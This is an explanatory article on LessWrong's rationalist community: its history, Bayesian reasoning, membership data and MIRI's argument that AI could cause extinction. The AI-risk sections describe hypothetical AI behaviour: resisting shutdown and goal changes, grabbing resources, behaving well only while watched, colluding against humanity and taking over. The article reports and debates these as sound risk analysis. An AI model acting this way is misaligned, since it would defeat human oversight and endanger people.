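# The rationalist community and its "doomers": origins, membership and disagreements about AI risk

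## The rationalist community and the argument that AI could end humanity

The rationalist community is a movement of people who try to reason better and act on their conclusions. It formed around LessWrong, an online forum that the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and several related blogs. LessWrong's members put great weight on evidence, and the community's name is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes, who held that people can gain knowledge of the world through reason, without the senses. Many members fear that advanced AI could end humanity, though they disagree widely about how likely that is and what to do about it.

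The team that runs LessWrong says the community aims to hold true beliefs and to be effective at accomplishing its goals. Both aims come from Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), which defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Those values can include other people's welfare, and neither kind of rationality requires emotional coldness.

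Yudkowsky judges beliefs by probability theory and actions by decision theory. For example, it is a mistake to think that Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz at all, because every accountant who plays jazz is also someone who plays jazz. Most real problems are far too complicated to calculate this way, which is why Yudkowsky thought the subject needed a whole website rather than one page of axioms.

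The rationalist community took an interest in AI early. Yudkowsky was already writing about it, the study of minds overlaps with the study of reasoning, and many members who wanted to improve the world as much as possible became convinced that AI would matter enormously. LessWrong's guide for new users describes AI as perhaps the most important topic for humanity. One commenter on the guide complained that newcomers would be told the site was about rationality and then find mostly posts about AI.

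### Updating on evidence

Members often express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them using Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that the odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

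Someone who thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true has a prior, or starting belief, with odds of 1 to 9. If they then see evidence that is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, they multiply the odds by four to get 4 to 9. That is a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31%, so the claim is still more likely false than true. This change in belief is called a Bayesian update.

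Only the ratio of four matters here. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* illustrates this with two medical tests. One comes up positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, and the other for 60% and 20%. A positive result from either test is equally strong evidence of sickness, because both are three times as likely to come up positive for a sick person as for a healthy one.

The table shows how the same three pieces of evidence change the beliefs of three people who started with different probabilities. Each piece is independent of the others and four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

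| Prior | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

All three people have followed the rule correctly, yet after two pieces of evidence one still thinks the claim very unlikely and another is nearly sure of it. More evidence of the same kind would bring their views closer together, but only if it arrives and they agree on how strong it is. People often disagree about the strength of evidence on AI risk. One person takes a chatbot's good behavior as strong evidence of safety, while another gives it almost no weight because they think a dangerous system would behave just as well while people were watching.

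Bayes' rule does not determine which prior probabilities to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long-running disagreement about how to choose them. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, meaning one whose probabilities don't contradict each other. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Members of the rationalist community can therefore use the same method of reasoning and still reach different estimates of the danger from AI.

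### The vocabulary of AI risk

Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned AI pursues other goals. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take days or decades. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes such a disaster, although people who quote a figure often have different outcomes and time spans in mind.

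### The argument in five steps

The best-known case for extinction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Its staff set it out in MIRI's *The Problem*, which they published in February 2025. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, expanded it that September in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

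1. Humans can build superintelligence, and probably will.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Most goals give an AI system reason to gain power and resist shutdown.
4. Training does not reliably install the goals that developers intend.
5. A misaligned superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.

Members disagree most about training. *IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong post named for the initials of the book's title, identifies the difficulty of alignment as the claim that sophisticated critics contest most, and treats the rest of the case as broadly accepted among people who have thought seriously about it. This slightly overstates the agreement, because members also dispute whether a misaligned superintelligence would win. They also disagree about the speed of takeoff, which the list leaves out but which affects both training and the outcome of a conflict.

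The argument that superintelligence can be built begins with the fact that no known law of physics makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence. MIRI adds that AI systems have tended to pass the human level soon after reaching it. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to being able to beat any human player, without studying human games. Leading companies are also trying to build AI that can do anything a person can, and stand to profit if they succeed. Some skeptics reply that the brain is too hard to replicate, or that superintelligence is too distant to worry about.

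The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. However intelligent a mind is, it can still pursue something that looks pointless to us. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with imaginary alien birds who care deeply that their nests hold a prime number of stones, and who find this as natural as humans find their own morality. The thesis is only that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible, and how often a real training process would produce one is a separate question.

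The argument about power is based on what helps a system reach its goal. Suppose an AI system has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. The ball will stay where it is if people switch the system off, and probably also if they give it a new goal. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to prevent both. It will also tend to acquire resources, since they help with almost anything. It doesn't need to feel fear or hatred to do this. MIRI compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because doing so helps it win.

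Some skeptics object that AI systems never truly want things as people do, and so will stay harmless. MIRI's staff answer that the danger depends on whether a system keeps steering toward an outcome when something gets in its way, not on whether it has feelings. They say companies are working to build systems that do this because they are useful for long and complicated tasks. The comparison with the chess program Stockfish supports the point that a system can pursue an outcome without feelings. It is a weaker guide to what AI systems will steer toward, because programmers gave Stockfish its objective directly, while the goals of a modern AI system emerge from training.

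### Where members divide over training

Engineers build a modern AI system by setting up a network of billions of numbers and letting an algorithm adjust them until the system's behavior scores well, rather than by writing the system line by line. MIRI describes such AIs as "grown, not designed". Developers can observe what the system does, but they cannot yet determine its goals from the numbers.

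A system can therefore learn the wrong goal and still score perfectly. *IABIED Book Review* gives an example from 2022, when researchers trained an AI to play the video game CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in training, so the AI's score could not show which goal it had learned.

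MIRI's larger example is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people came to care about sweet food and sex, which used to help spread genes, rather than about spreading genes itself. They then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. MIRI expects training to go wrong in the same way, leaving a superintelligence with goals that matched the intended ones only under training conditions.

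There are good reasons to doubt that the comparison holds. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that no engineer oversaw evolution, pausing it to run tests and change course. The CoinRun researchers could have scattered the coins during training as well, which would have made the intended goal easier to pick out. Kraus's main ground for optimism is that people might use AI systems to speed up alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence.

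Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also think tests on a weaker system can't show that a more powerful one is safe, because only the more powerful one is able to take over. The first real test, they argue, would therefore happen when a system already has that ability and a failure would be fatal.

The reviewer on LessWrong is puzzled at first by the authors' confidence, since they also say that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want. The reviewer explains it by comparison with a lottery, where you can have no idea which number will win and still be nearly certain that yours won't. Likewise, if almost all possible goals are incompatible with human survival, not knowing which goal a superintelligence will have is no reason to expect survival. But this prior applies only if training resembles a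 random draw from all possible goals. Developers repeatedly select for helpful behavior, and the disagreement is about how much that selection narrows the range of goals.

### Who would win, and how fast

MIRI's staff ask readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people, which would give them roughly two hundred years of thinking every week. The staff concede that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but they expect a superintelligence to work around this with careful planning and very small, fast machinery.

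Kraus is not convinced, because intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could make it harder to create a pathogen, and cheaper AI systems could watch the powerful ones for signs of plotting. A superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents could side with one another against humanity. The agents would therefore be allies if developers can align most AI systems fairly well, but only more opponents if developers can align none.

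Another hope draws on some economists' reasoning about the law of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker, so a superintelligence might find humans worth keeping. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and that the law doesn't protect the weaker party when the stronger one gains more by taking than by trading.

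The argument also depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI jumps from manageable to overwhelming in one step, developers get no practice on systems that are nearly as dangerous. Kraus sees no firm reason to expect such a jump, and without one, people could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. A similar exchange took place in the comments on the LessWrong version of *The Problem*. One commenter suggested softening a passage to say that AIs outcompete human professionals within a handful of years of becoming competitive with them. Another replied that this would substantially complicate the case for AI takeover. It would, because a few years of AI at about the human level would give people time to notice trouble and prepare.

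Small differences in the probability given to each step produce large differences in the conclusion. If someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. Reaching 90% through these steps alone requires an average of about 98% for each. Someone can therefore think every step is likely and still arrive at a much lower estimate than MIRI's, although they would have to add the chance of any other routes to disaster they see.

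Many people who worry about AI are in that position. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, says in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". He writes that when he asked MIRI what set it apart, the answer was "moral clarity". The LessWrong reviewer says people who hold the book's view are also called "AI doomers", but others use the word much more loosely.

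The dispute matters more in practice if such systems could arrive soon. In February 2025 MIRI's staff wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it took another two decades. On that timetable, companies and governments would have to decide how far to trust such systems before the argument over alignment is settled.

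## From transhumanist mailing lists to LessWrong and its offshoots, 1996 to 2021

Many of the first rationalists met on email lists about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. One of the most important in the 1990s was the Extropians list. In its early years, members paid to join and could not forward messages to outsiders, and nobody archived the messages. When Yudkowsky (1999) learned that about five years of messages might be gone, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

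In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to the Extropians, Yudkowsky describes borrowing *True Names*, by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, from a library. He read there that human history would one day reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass beyond human understanding, and he decided on the spot to spend the rest of his life on the subject. By the Singularity, Yudkowsky meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's.

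A few months later, aged 17, Yudkowsky published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to the Extropians on November 18, 1996, and offered them a provisional meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996).

### The case for hurrying

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs his 1997 argument for hurrying to build a superintelligence. He reasoned that life either has a meaning or does not. If it does not, all outcomes are equally good, so building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. If it does, people need a superintelligence to find that meaning, because philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years.

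The argument is a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose the probability that life has meaning is *p*, and that in this case building a superintelligence is better than not building one by an amount *B*. If life has no meaning, the difference is zero. The expected advantage of building is then

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pB*.

The answer depends only on whether *B* is positive, however small *p* is. Yudkowsky assumed that it was, because he thought any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. He was mistaken because, by the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could understand what people mean by "right" and still pursue something else, and *B* could then be disastrously negative. He also admits that he was skilled at refuting other people's arguments but never examined his own as strictly.

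In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he turned the argument into a program of work. He set 2010 as the target date for superintelligence and preferred 2005. He already feared human extinction, but from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, which he thought could lead to a war that nobody survived. He saw AI as the way to avoid this. Programmers would build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesign itself, and they had to finish before anyone built nanotechnological weapons.

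Yudkowsky wanted volunteers around the world to develop the core software as open source. He was ready to resist or evade regulation, and thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China. He proposed a nonprofit to fund the work and hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would be its main donors. The nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in July 2000 and soon dropped the open-source plan in favor of a private research team.

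In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, and approved each subscriber himself. Another list, SL4, followed. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most startling ideas about the future.

Sources disagree about when Yudkowsky created SL4. LessWrong's page on its early history gives the date as "around 2001", while Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to February 6, 2000. The list's archive shows that 2000 is right. On April 2 of that year a subscriber, Greg A (2000), replied to a message another member had sent to the list on March 12. The earlier message passed on a newspaper report about Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies could cause something like human extinction within two generations. SL4's members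 were therefore reading about extinction from the list's first weeks, when Yudkowsky still wanted to speed up AI.

### How Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence

Around 2000 Yudkowsky began to study what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. At first this was only a backup in case life turned out to have no meaning, since a superintelligence would then have no true morality to discover and its programmers would need to have given it one.

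The backup let him abandon his old view gradually. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, without having to ask whether his plans still made sense. By 2001 he accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute could afford it.

He dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on September 30, 2008, he recalls asking what his AI proposals from 1997 would have done and concluding that they would have killed him and everyone else. For six years he had kept repairing his reasons without changing his plans.

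Yudkowsky also realized that he had never truly believed the future could go wrong. He had worried about other technologies destroying humanity first, but had assumed that a superintelligence, once built, would be too smart to turn out badly. He now thought that a project could have good intentions, follow the rules of science and be safer than all its rivals, and still kill everyone. The only safe policy would have been to wait until he knew that he could proceed without disaster. The essay dates the start of his "training as a rationalist" to this realization.

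This account is a memoir, and Yudkowsky warns in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he does not trust his memory of what he used to think. The 1996 announcement and the 1999 plan survive and confirm his early enthusiasm, but it is less certain when he changed his mind. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes a message from December 9, 2002, in which Yudkowsky said that the institute worked on AI because society would not pay for research on enhancing human intelligence and because computers kept getting faster. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after he changed his mind.

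It could be either, because after the reversal Yudkowsky still meant to build a superintelligence, but only once he knew how to make it safe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the same comments that this would take too long. He argued that a small group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose to one that did not, and its work would then have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not add safety to a finished design, because doing the right thing had to be the whole system's purpose. He had seen rivals ignore problems that looked certain to be fatal, and did not think their haste was a reason for him to rush too.

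### From SL4 to the Sequences

Yudkowsky had learned from his own mistake that a clever person could reason badly about AI for years, and he saw more examples on SL4. According to LessWrong, he often complained on the list that people could not think in ways he considered obviously rational, and he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem. One member remembers an exchange that so exasperated him that he wrote a guide to the theorem.

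The list was already fairly selective. In a notice about its first online chat, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that SL4 had a "topic focus" and preferred advanced subjects to repeating the basics. But an interest in advanced subjects did not make people good at reasoning about them. Yudkowsky largely withdrew from the list to research AI safety, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to teach the reasoning skills that such research required. He hoped to return to research once a lasting community could produce more researchers.

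Yudkowsky found an audience on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Its early contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several other academics, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it. Yudkowsky posted almost every day for long stretches, and readers came to know his essays as the Sequences. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 collection, contains more than 300 of them.

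The Sequences cover probability, evolution, how words mislead people, and the psychology of error. One typical lesson is about motivated skepticism. People tend to ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a claim they like, but whether it *forces* them to believe a claim they dislike. The same evidence can meet the first standard but not the second, so someone can examine a great deal of it and never change their mind. Yudkowsky thought he had made this mistake in 1997.

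In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued on the blog about how suddenly AI would become powerful. MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

LessWrong opened in test form in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's essays as its first material, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Other people could post on LessWrong from March 5, and readers could vote posts and comments up or down, as on Reddit. Some of the first users came from SL4, but anyone interested in reasoning could join. The Sequences gave newcomers a shared vocabulary.

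### Fan fiction, workshops and new money

At its peak, between 2011 and 2013, LessWrong received more than 15,000 page views a day. Yudkowsky brought in many readers with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he serialized online from February 2010 to March 2015. It uses the characters and world of J. K. Rowling's books to teach science and reasoning. The novel also brought in donors. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of MIRI, four named the novel.

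Members also began to teach in person. They held a short rationality camp in the summer of 2011 and filed the paperwork for a nonprofit that July. The nonprofit took the name Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. It ran workshops on techniques people could use in their own lives and developed most of its material offline. The Singularity Institute became MIRI in January 2013 and concentrated on research.

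Scott Alexander, who had been a popular writer on LessWrong, started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He wrote about psychiatry, politics and many other subjects, and many of his readers had never used LessWrong. In the same month Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, launched MetaMed, a company that researched patients' medical problems for them. Its founders were betting that careful reasoning could beat ordinary medical expertise.

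Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, developed alongside these projects and shared many of their members. Effective altruists took much of their way of reasoning from the Sequences, including the habit of judging actions by expected value. For example, a bet that wins $10 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses $1 will probably lose, but it is worth $1.75 on average. By the same arithmetic, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can look more valuable than a large and certain benefit to a few people. This reasoning led many effective altruists to take an interest in AI, though others preferred to work on global poverty or the welfare of farmed animals.

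Much of the community's life moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Members lived in group houses, especially in Berkeley, where MIRI has its office, and met at parties as well as at work. This made it easier to start organizations together, but it meant that people elsewhere saw less of what was going on.

Yudkowsky largely got the rich Silicon Valley donors he had hoped for. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, were among the most important early supporters of his institute. According to Rice's timeline, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, made three grants totaling about $1.8 million in 2016: $1,035,000 to CFAR, $304,000 for a CFAR summer program and $500,000 to MIRI. Open Philanthropy took the danger of AI seriously, but it had "strong reservations" about the MIRI technical research it had reviewed,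 so its grant to MIRI was not an endorsement of that work.

### The site's decline and relaunch

While LessWrong's offshoots grew, many of its central members stopped posting on the site around 2013. Organizations and friendships that LessWrong had helped to create drew some of them away. By the site's own account, members were busy with life in the Bay Area and new projects, and prominent writers preferred blogs where they did not have to consider whether a subject suited the site. Yudkowsky could return to AI research because MIRI now had enough supporters.

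The site also had trouble with its voting system. In July 2014 moderators banned a user for downvoting everything certain people wrote, and by December he had apparently come back under another name. They banned another user for similar behavior a year later. In December 2016 they switched off downvoting. By then activity had fallen so far that some people had declared the site dead.

Several members tried to revive LessWrong in 2016, and the following year a team under Oliver Habryka took it over. The team rebuilt the software from scratch and opened the new version to the public on September 20, 2017. The new site had full-time developers, whereas volunteers had maintained the old one. According to LessWrong, activity recovered and has held steady since.

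CFAR had tried to make people more rational by training them as individuals, but psychologists were failing to reproduce many of the results that had made such training look promising. One famous experiment seemed to show that people walk more slowly after reading words they associate with old age, but later researchers failed to find the effect. By 2014 many alumni of CFAR's workshops thought the main benefit was the company of other alumni. Habryka's new team put more weight on argument between people, since others often notice a mistake that its author cannot see. The team set out to build a community and the tools it needed to make progress on the world's most pressing problems.

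In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure, and it later opened Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. Alexander took Slate Star Codex down in June 2020 because a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his full name, and in January 2021 he started a successor, Astral Codex Ten.

### Was rationality a means or an end?

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky taught rationality to find and train people who could work on AI safety. The programmer Eric Raymond gives a different history in *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021). Raymond is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky and had been looking for ways to think more clearly since the 1970s. He believes dozens or perhaps hundreds of others were doing the same, mostly without knowing of one another, and that they kept finding the same books.

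Raymond traces this older tradition to four sources. The most useful to him was General Semantics, a system that Alfred Korzybski developed in the 1930s. Its best-known maxim, "the map is not the territory", means that a belief about the world is different from the world itself. Analytic philosophy contributed the habit of looking for the source of a puzzle in the language used to describe it. Zen Buddhism offered practice in relying less on words and preconceptions. Science fiction supplied the ambition to think better, as in Robert Heinlein's story "Gulf" (1949), in which a secret group of ordinary humans train themselves to think faster and more accurately than everyone else.

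Raymond checked these influences with Yudkowsky, who reports having read 18 of the 26 works on Raymond's list of sources. Those 18 include "Gulf" and a popular introduction to General Semantics, but not Korzybski's own book. Yudkowsky had also not read what Raymond considers the core texts of analytic philosophy, and picked up their ideas from other writers. The overlap shows only which ideas were available to Yudkowsky, not why he spent years writing the Sequences. Raymond does not present his essay as an account of where Yudkowsky got his ideas.

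The evidence on that point favors AI. Yudkowsky dates his training in rationality to when he discovered that his AI plans would have been fatal, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he describes his posts on Overcoming Bias as "the letter I wish I could have written to myself". This supports LessWrong's account, though it suggests "recruitment" is too narrow a word, because he wanted to correct a kind of mistake he had made himself and which he thought would do the most damage in AI.

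Other evidence is compatible with both accounts. Rice notes that LessWrong banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI when it first opened. That seems odd for a site meant to produce AI researchers, but someone who had watched the arguments on SL4 might well have wanted people to learn to reason before they talked about AI.

Raymond's history better explains why so many people came, because concern about AI cannot account for readers who arrived through a Harry Potter novel or a blog about psychiatry and stayed for the arguments. But the appeal of an old tradition cannot explain why a movement formed when it did. The tradition's followers had spent decades without one, and Raymond himself says they had no community or shared system until Yudkowsky provided them. Yudkowsky built the meeting place largely because of AI, but people could join for the reasoning alone, without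 any particular view on whether AI would kill them.

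## Who counts as a rationalist

The rationalist community has never had a fee, a membership roll or a creed, so people disagree about who belongs to it. Possible criteria include calling oneself a rationalist, having read the Sequences, taking part online, following the community's norms of argument, belonging to its social network, and believing that AI is a grave risk. Many people meet only some of these criteria.

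### The census and who answers it

The best figures come from the LessWrong census, an online survey that anyone can take. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists results going back to 2009. The figures here are from the 2023 census, which received 558 responses. Volunteers ran it again in 2024 and 2025, so some of the numbers may have changed.

The median respondent was 29 years old. Half lived in the United States, and 79% were white and not Hispanic. Three quarters were cisgender men, 10% were cisgender women and 6% were transgender women. More than half worked or studied in computing, including 16% in AI. Two thirds were atheists with no spiritual beliefs. As a political label, 32% chose liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat and 2% conservative. Nearly two thirds leaned toward consequentialism, the view that the results of an act make it right or wrong.

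These people chose to follow a link to the survey. About 76% found it on LessWrong and 17% on Discord, a chat service. The organizer, who posts as Screwtape, advertised the survey in one place after another and tracked how many responses came in after each, so advertising in different places could have produced a different mix of people. The number of responses also varies far too much to track the community's size. It was 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020, a drop of 98%. *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, thanks 5,975 people, more than ten times as many as took the 2023 LessWrong census, so the community looks much larger if it includes all of his readers.

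Respondents also choose which questions to answer. Only 137 of the 558 gave an IQ score. Their average score was 135, but people with high scores may be more willing to report them, so the average is poor evidence about the other 421.

Taking the census does not make someone a rationalist either. In the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, Screwtape also invites anyone who thinks "I'm not really a rationalist, more just rationalist adjacent" to take part, partly to provide a comparison group. So the census can't settle who belongs, but it does show how differently the tests for membership would classify the same respondents.

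| Test | Answer in the 2023 census | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 38.2% |
| Founding texts | Had read about half or more | 59.4% |
| Taking part online | Had posted or commented on LessWrong | 57.6% |
| Social network | Had attended a LessWrong meetup | 39.9% |
| Social network | Attended meetups regularly | 14.1% |
| Social network | Otherwise met members in everyday life, at least sometimes | 27.0% |

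### Where each test fails

The simplest test is whether someone calls themselves a rationalist. But some active members prefer "aspiring rationalist" because "rationalist" can sound like a boast. The test could therefore exclude someone who has organized meetups for ten years but finds the label immodest, while including someone who adopted it after reading one blog post.

People can know the community's ideas from reading the Sequences without accepting them. A membership test based on having read them would therefore include a critic who read every essay in order to refute it. It might also exclude someone who arrived through Alexander's blog and made most of their friends at its meetups. About 9% of census respondents had read none of the Sequences, and a third of those had not known they existed.

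Defining membership by online participation has a similar problem. If members had to post on LessWrong, the central members who drifted away from the site around 2013 would count as having left the community while they were building much of it.

The norms of argument include stating how confident you are, saying what would change your mind, and answering the best version of an opposing view. Following them is a poor test of who is a rationalist, because many scientists who have never heard of LessWrong do so and many rationalists often don't. The test also makes membership a form of praise. If only people who reason well count as rationalists, the community can disown anyone who reasons badly, and nobody could ever find that it had misled a member.

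The social network matters because people in it hire, fund, house and marry one another. About 16% of census respondents had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through the community, but 60.1% attended no meetups. Defining rationalists by their personal ties would include a core group, much of it in Berkeley, but exclude most of the people who answered the census.

Fear of AI is the least reliable test of whether someone is a rationalist. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but he came to that view through a career in AI research, not through LessWrong. The test would also exclude members who joined only because they were interested in reasoning.

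### A tribe that outgrows its founding belief

Scott Alexander offers a reason why all these tests fail in his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *The Ideology Is Not the Movement*. He argues that a group often begins with people who are already alike in some way but have not found one another. A "rallying flag", such as a belief or an event, brings them together. They then develop their own jokes, heroes, customs and enemies, until the group no longer depends on the flag. In time it may dissolve back into the wider culture.

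One of Alexander's examples is the split between Sunni and Shia Muslims, which began with a dispute over who should succeed Muhammad. Someone who studied only the merits of the candidates would learn little about how the two communities live today. Alexander thinks the same is true of the rationalists, and jokes that their community is about Yudkowsky being the rightful caliph. Yudkowsky's writing was the flag that attracted people who turned out to get along, so Alexander sees nothing odd about members who reject one of Yudkowsky's main beliefs.

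The census partly supports this. Most respondents had not finished the Sequences, so reading the founding texts is no longer a condition of entry. Respondents are also alike in ways the Sequences don't require, such as their age and their work with computers. This fits the idea that the Sequences attracted people who already had much in common, but a survey taken at one time can't separate the views people brought with them from those they picked up. For example, about 60% came from families they described as theist, but the census does not show how many had stopped believing before they found LessWrong.

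The evidence for a shared way of life is weaker. Only 18% of respondents had ever attended a Secular Solstice, the community's winter celebration, and the median time spent on LessWrong was ten minutes a day. "Tribe" describes the people in Berkeley group houses well, but many of the others seem to take part mainly by reading.

Alexander also wrote before LessWrong's relaunch. Since then, AI has become the main subject on the site. The fear that it could end humanity, a founding concern the community had seemed to outgrow, now influences where many members work and donate. Alexander's account still explains why someone can belong without sharing that fear, but it understates how much the fear affects what the community does.

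His most useful suggestion is to look at a group's history rather than search for a belief that all its members share. By this approach, a rationalist is someone who takes part in the network of people, sites and organizations that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays and regards that network as partly their own. People can fit this definition to different degrees, and it makes some hard cases easier to decide.

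### Readers, dissenters and neighbors

About 23% of respondents read LessWrong without an account, and another 20% had an account but had never posted. Suppose one of them has read all the Sequences and uses Bayes' rule at work, but has never spoken to another rationalist. This person has adopted the community's ideas as fully as anyone, but is a member only in a limited sense, because nobody in it knows them, can argue with them or could be responsible for what they do.

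Any test that required agreement with Yudkowsky about AI would exclude Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate, whose blog Overcoming Bias first carried the Sequences. Hanson stayed there when LessWrong split off, so it is easier to call him a founder of the community than to say how far he belongs to what came later.

The post-rationalists learned from the community but came to think that it relies too much on explicit reasoning. Many of them take more interest in intuition, meditation and ritual. In the census, 3.9% considered themselves members of this group and 12.4% said "sorta". For a related scene known as TPOT ("this part of Twitter"), which is linked to a festival called Vibecamp, 5.6% considered themselves members and 7.3% said "sorta". These figures probably miss many post-rationalists, since someone who has moved on from LessWrong is less likely to see its census. Post-rationalists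 who still attend the parties and argue with their old friends remain in the network, whatever they think of the Sequences, while those who have left are former members whose views still owe something to the community.

Effective altruists are the largest of these groups and the easiest to miscount. In the census, 28.2% of respondents considered themselves members of effective altruism, 34.7% said "sorta" and 37.1% said no. These are shares of the census respondents, so they don't show how many effective altruists are rationalists. For example, if there were 1,000 rationalists and 10,000 effective altruists, and 282 people were both, 28% of the rationalists would be effective altruists but fewer than 3% of the effective altruists would be rationalists.

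Effective altruists and rationalists also differ in their politics. In the effective altruists' own 2024 survey, 7.3% of respondents were libertarian, compared with a quarter of LessWrong respondents, although the two surveys offered different choices. Someone who gives to malaria charities, has never used LessWrong and dislikes being associated with it is not a rationalist, even if their habit of comparing expected values came from there, because sharing a method is not enough to make someone a member against their will.

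### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small group around Ziz LaSota. People in the group do not use the name or accept that they have a leader. LaSota moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, went to CFAR events, and in 2017 began gathering people to live on boats as a "Rationalist Fleet". She then fell out with CFAR and MIRI, which she and her associates accused of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and others at a protest against a CFAR event.

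News reports link the Zizians to six deaths. Two of the dead were associates of the group who were shot by people outside it. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven members were in jail awaiting trial in early 2026. Coverage through November 2026 reports no conviction for any of the deaths.

| Deaths | Whom prosecutors have charged | Latest reported status |
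|---|---|---|
| An associate, whom the landlord Curtis Lind shot during an alleged attack on him in California, November 2022 | Two members, over the attack and the death | Trial due in January 2027 |
| A married couple in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter, a member, with murder | Charges filed in June 2026 |
| Curtis Lind, in California, January 2025 | Another member, with murder | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
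| Border Patrol agent David Maland and an associate, in Vermont, January 2025 | The associate's companion, with murdering Maland | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

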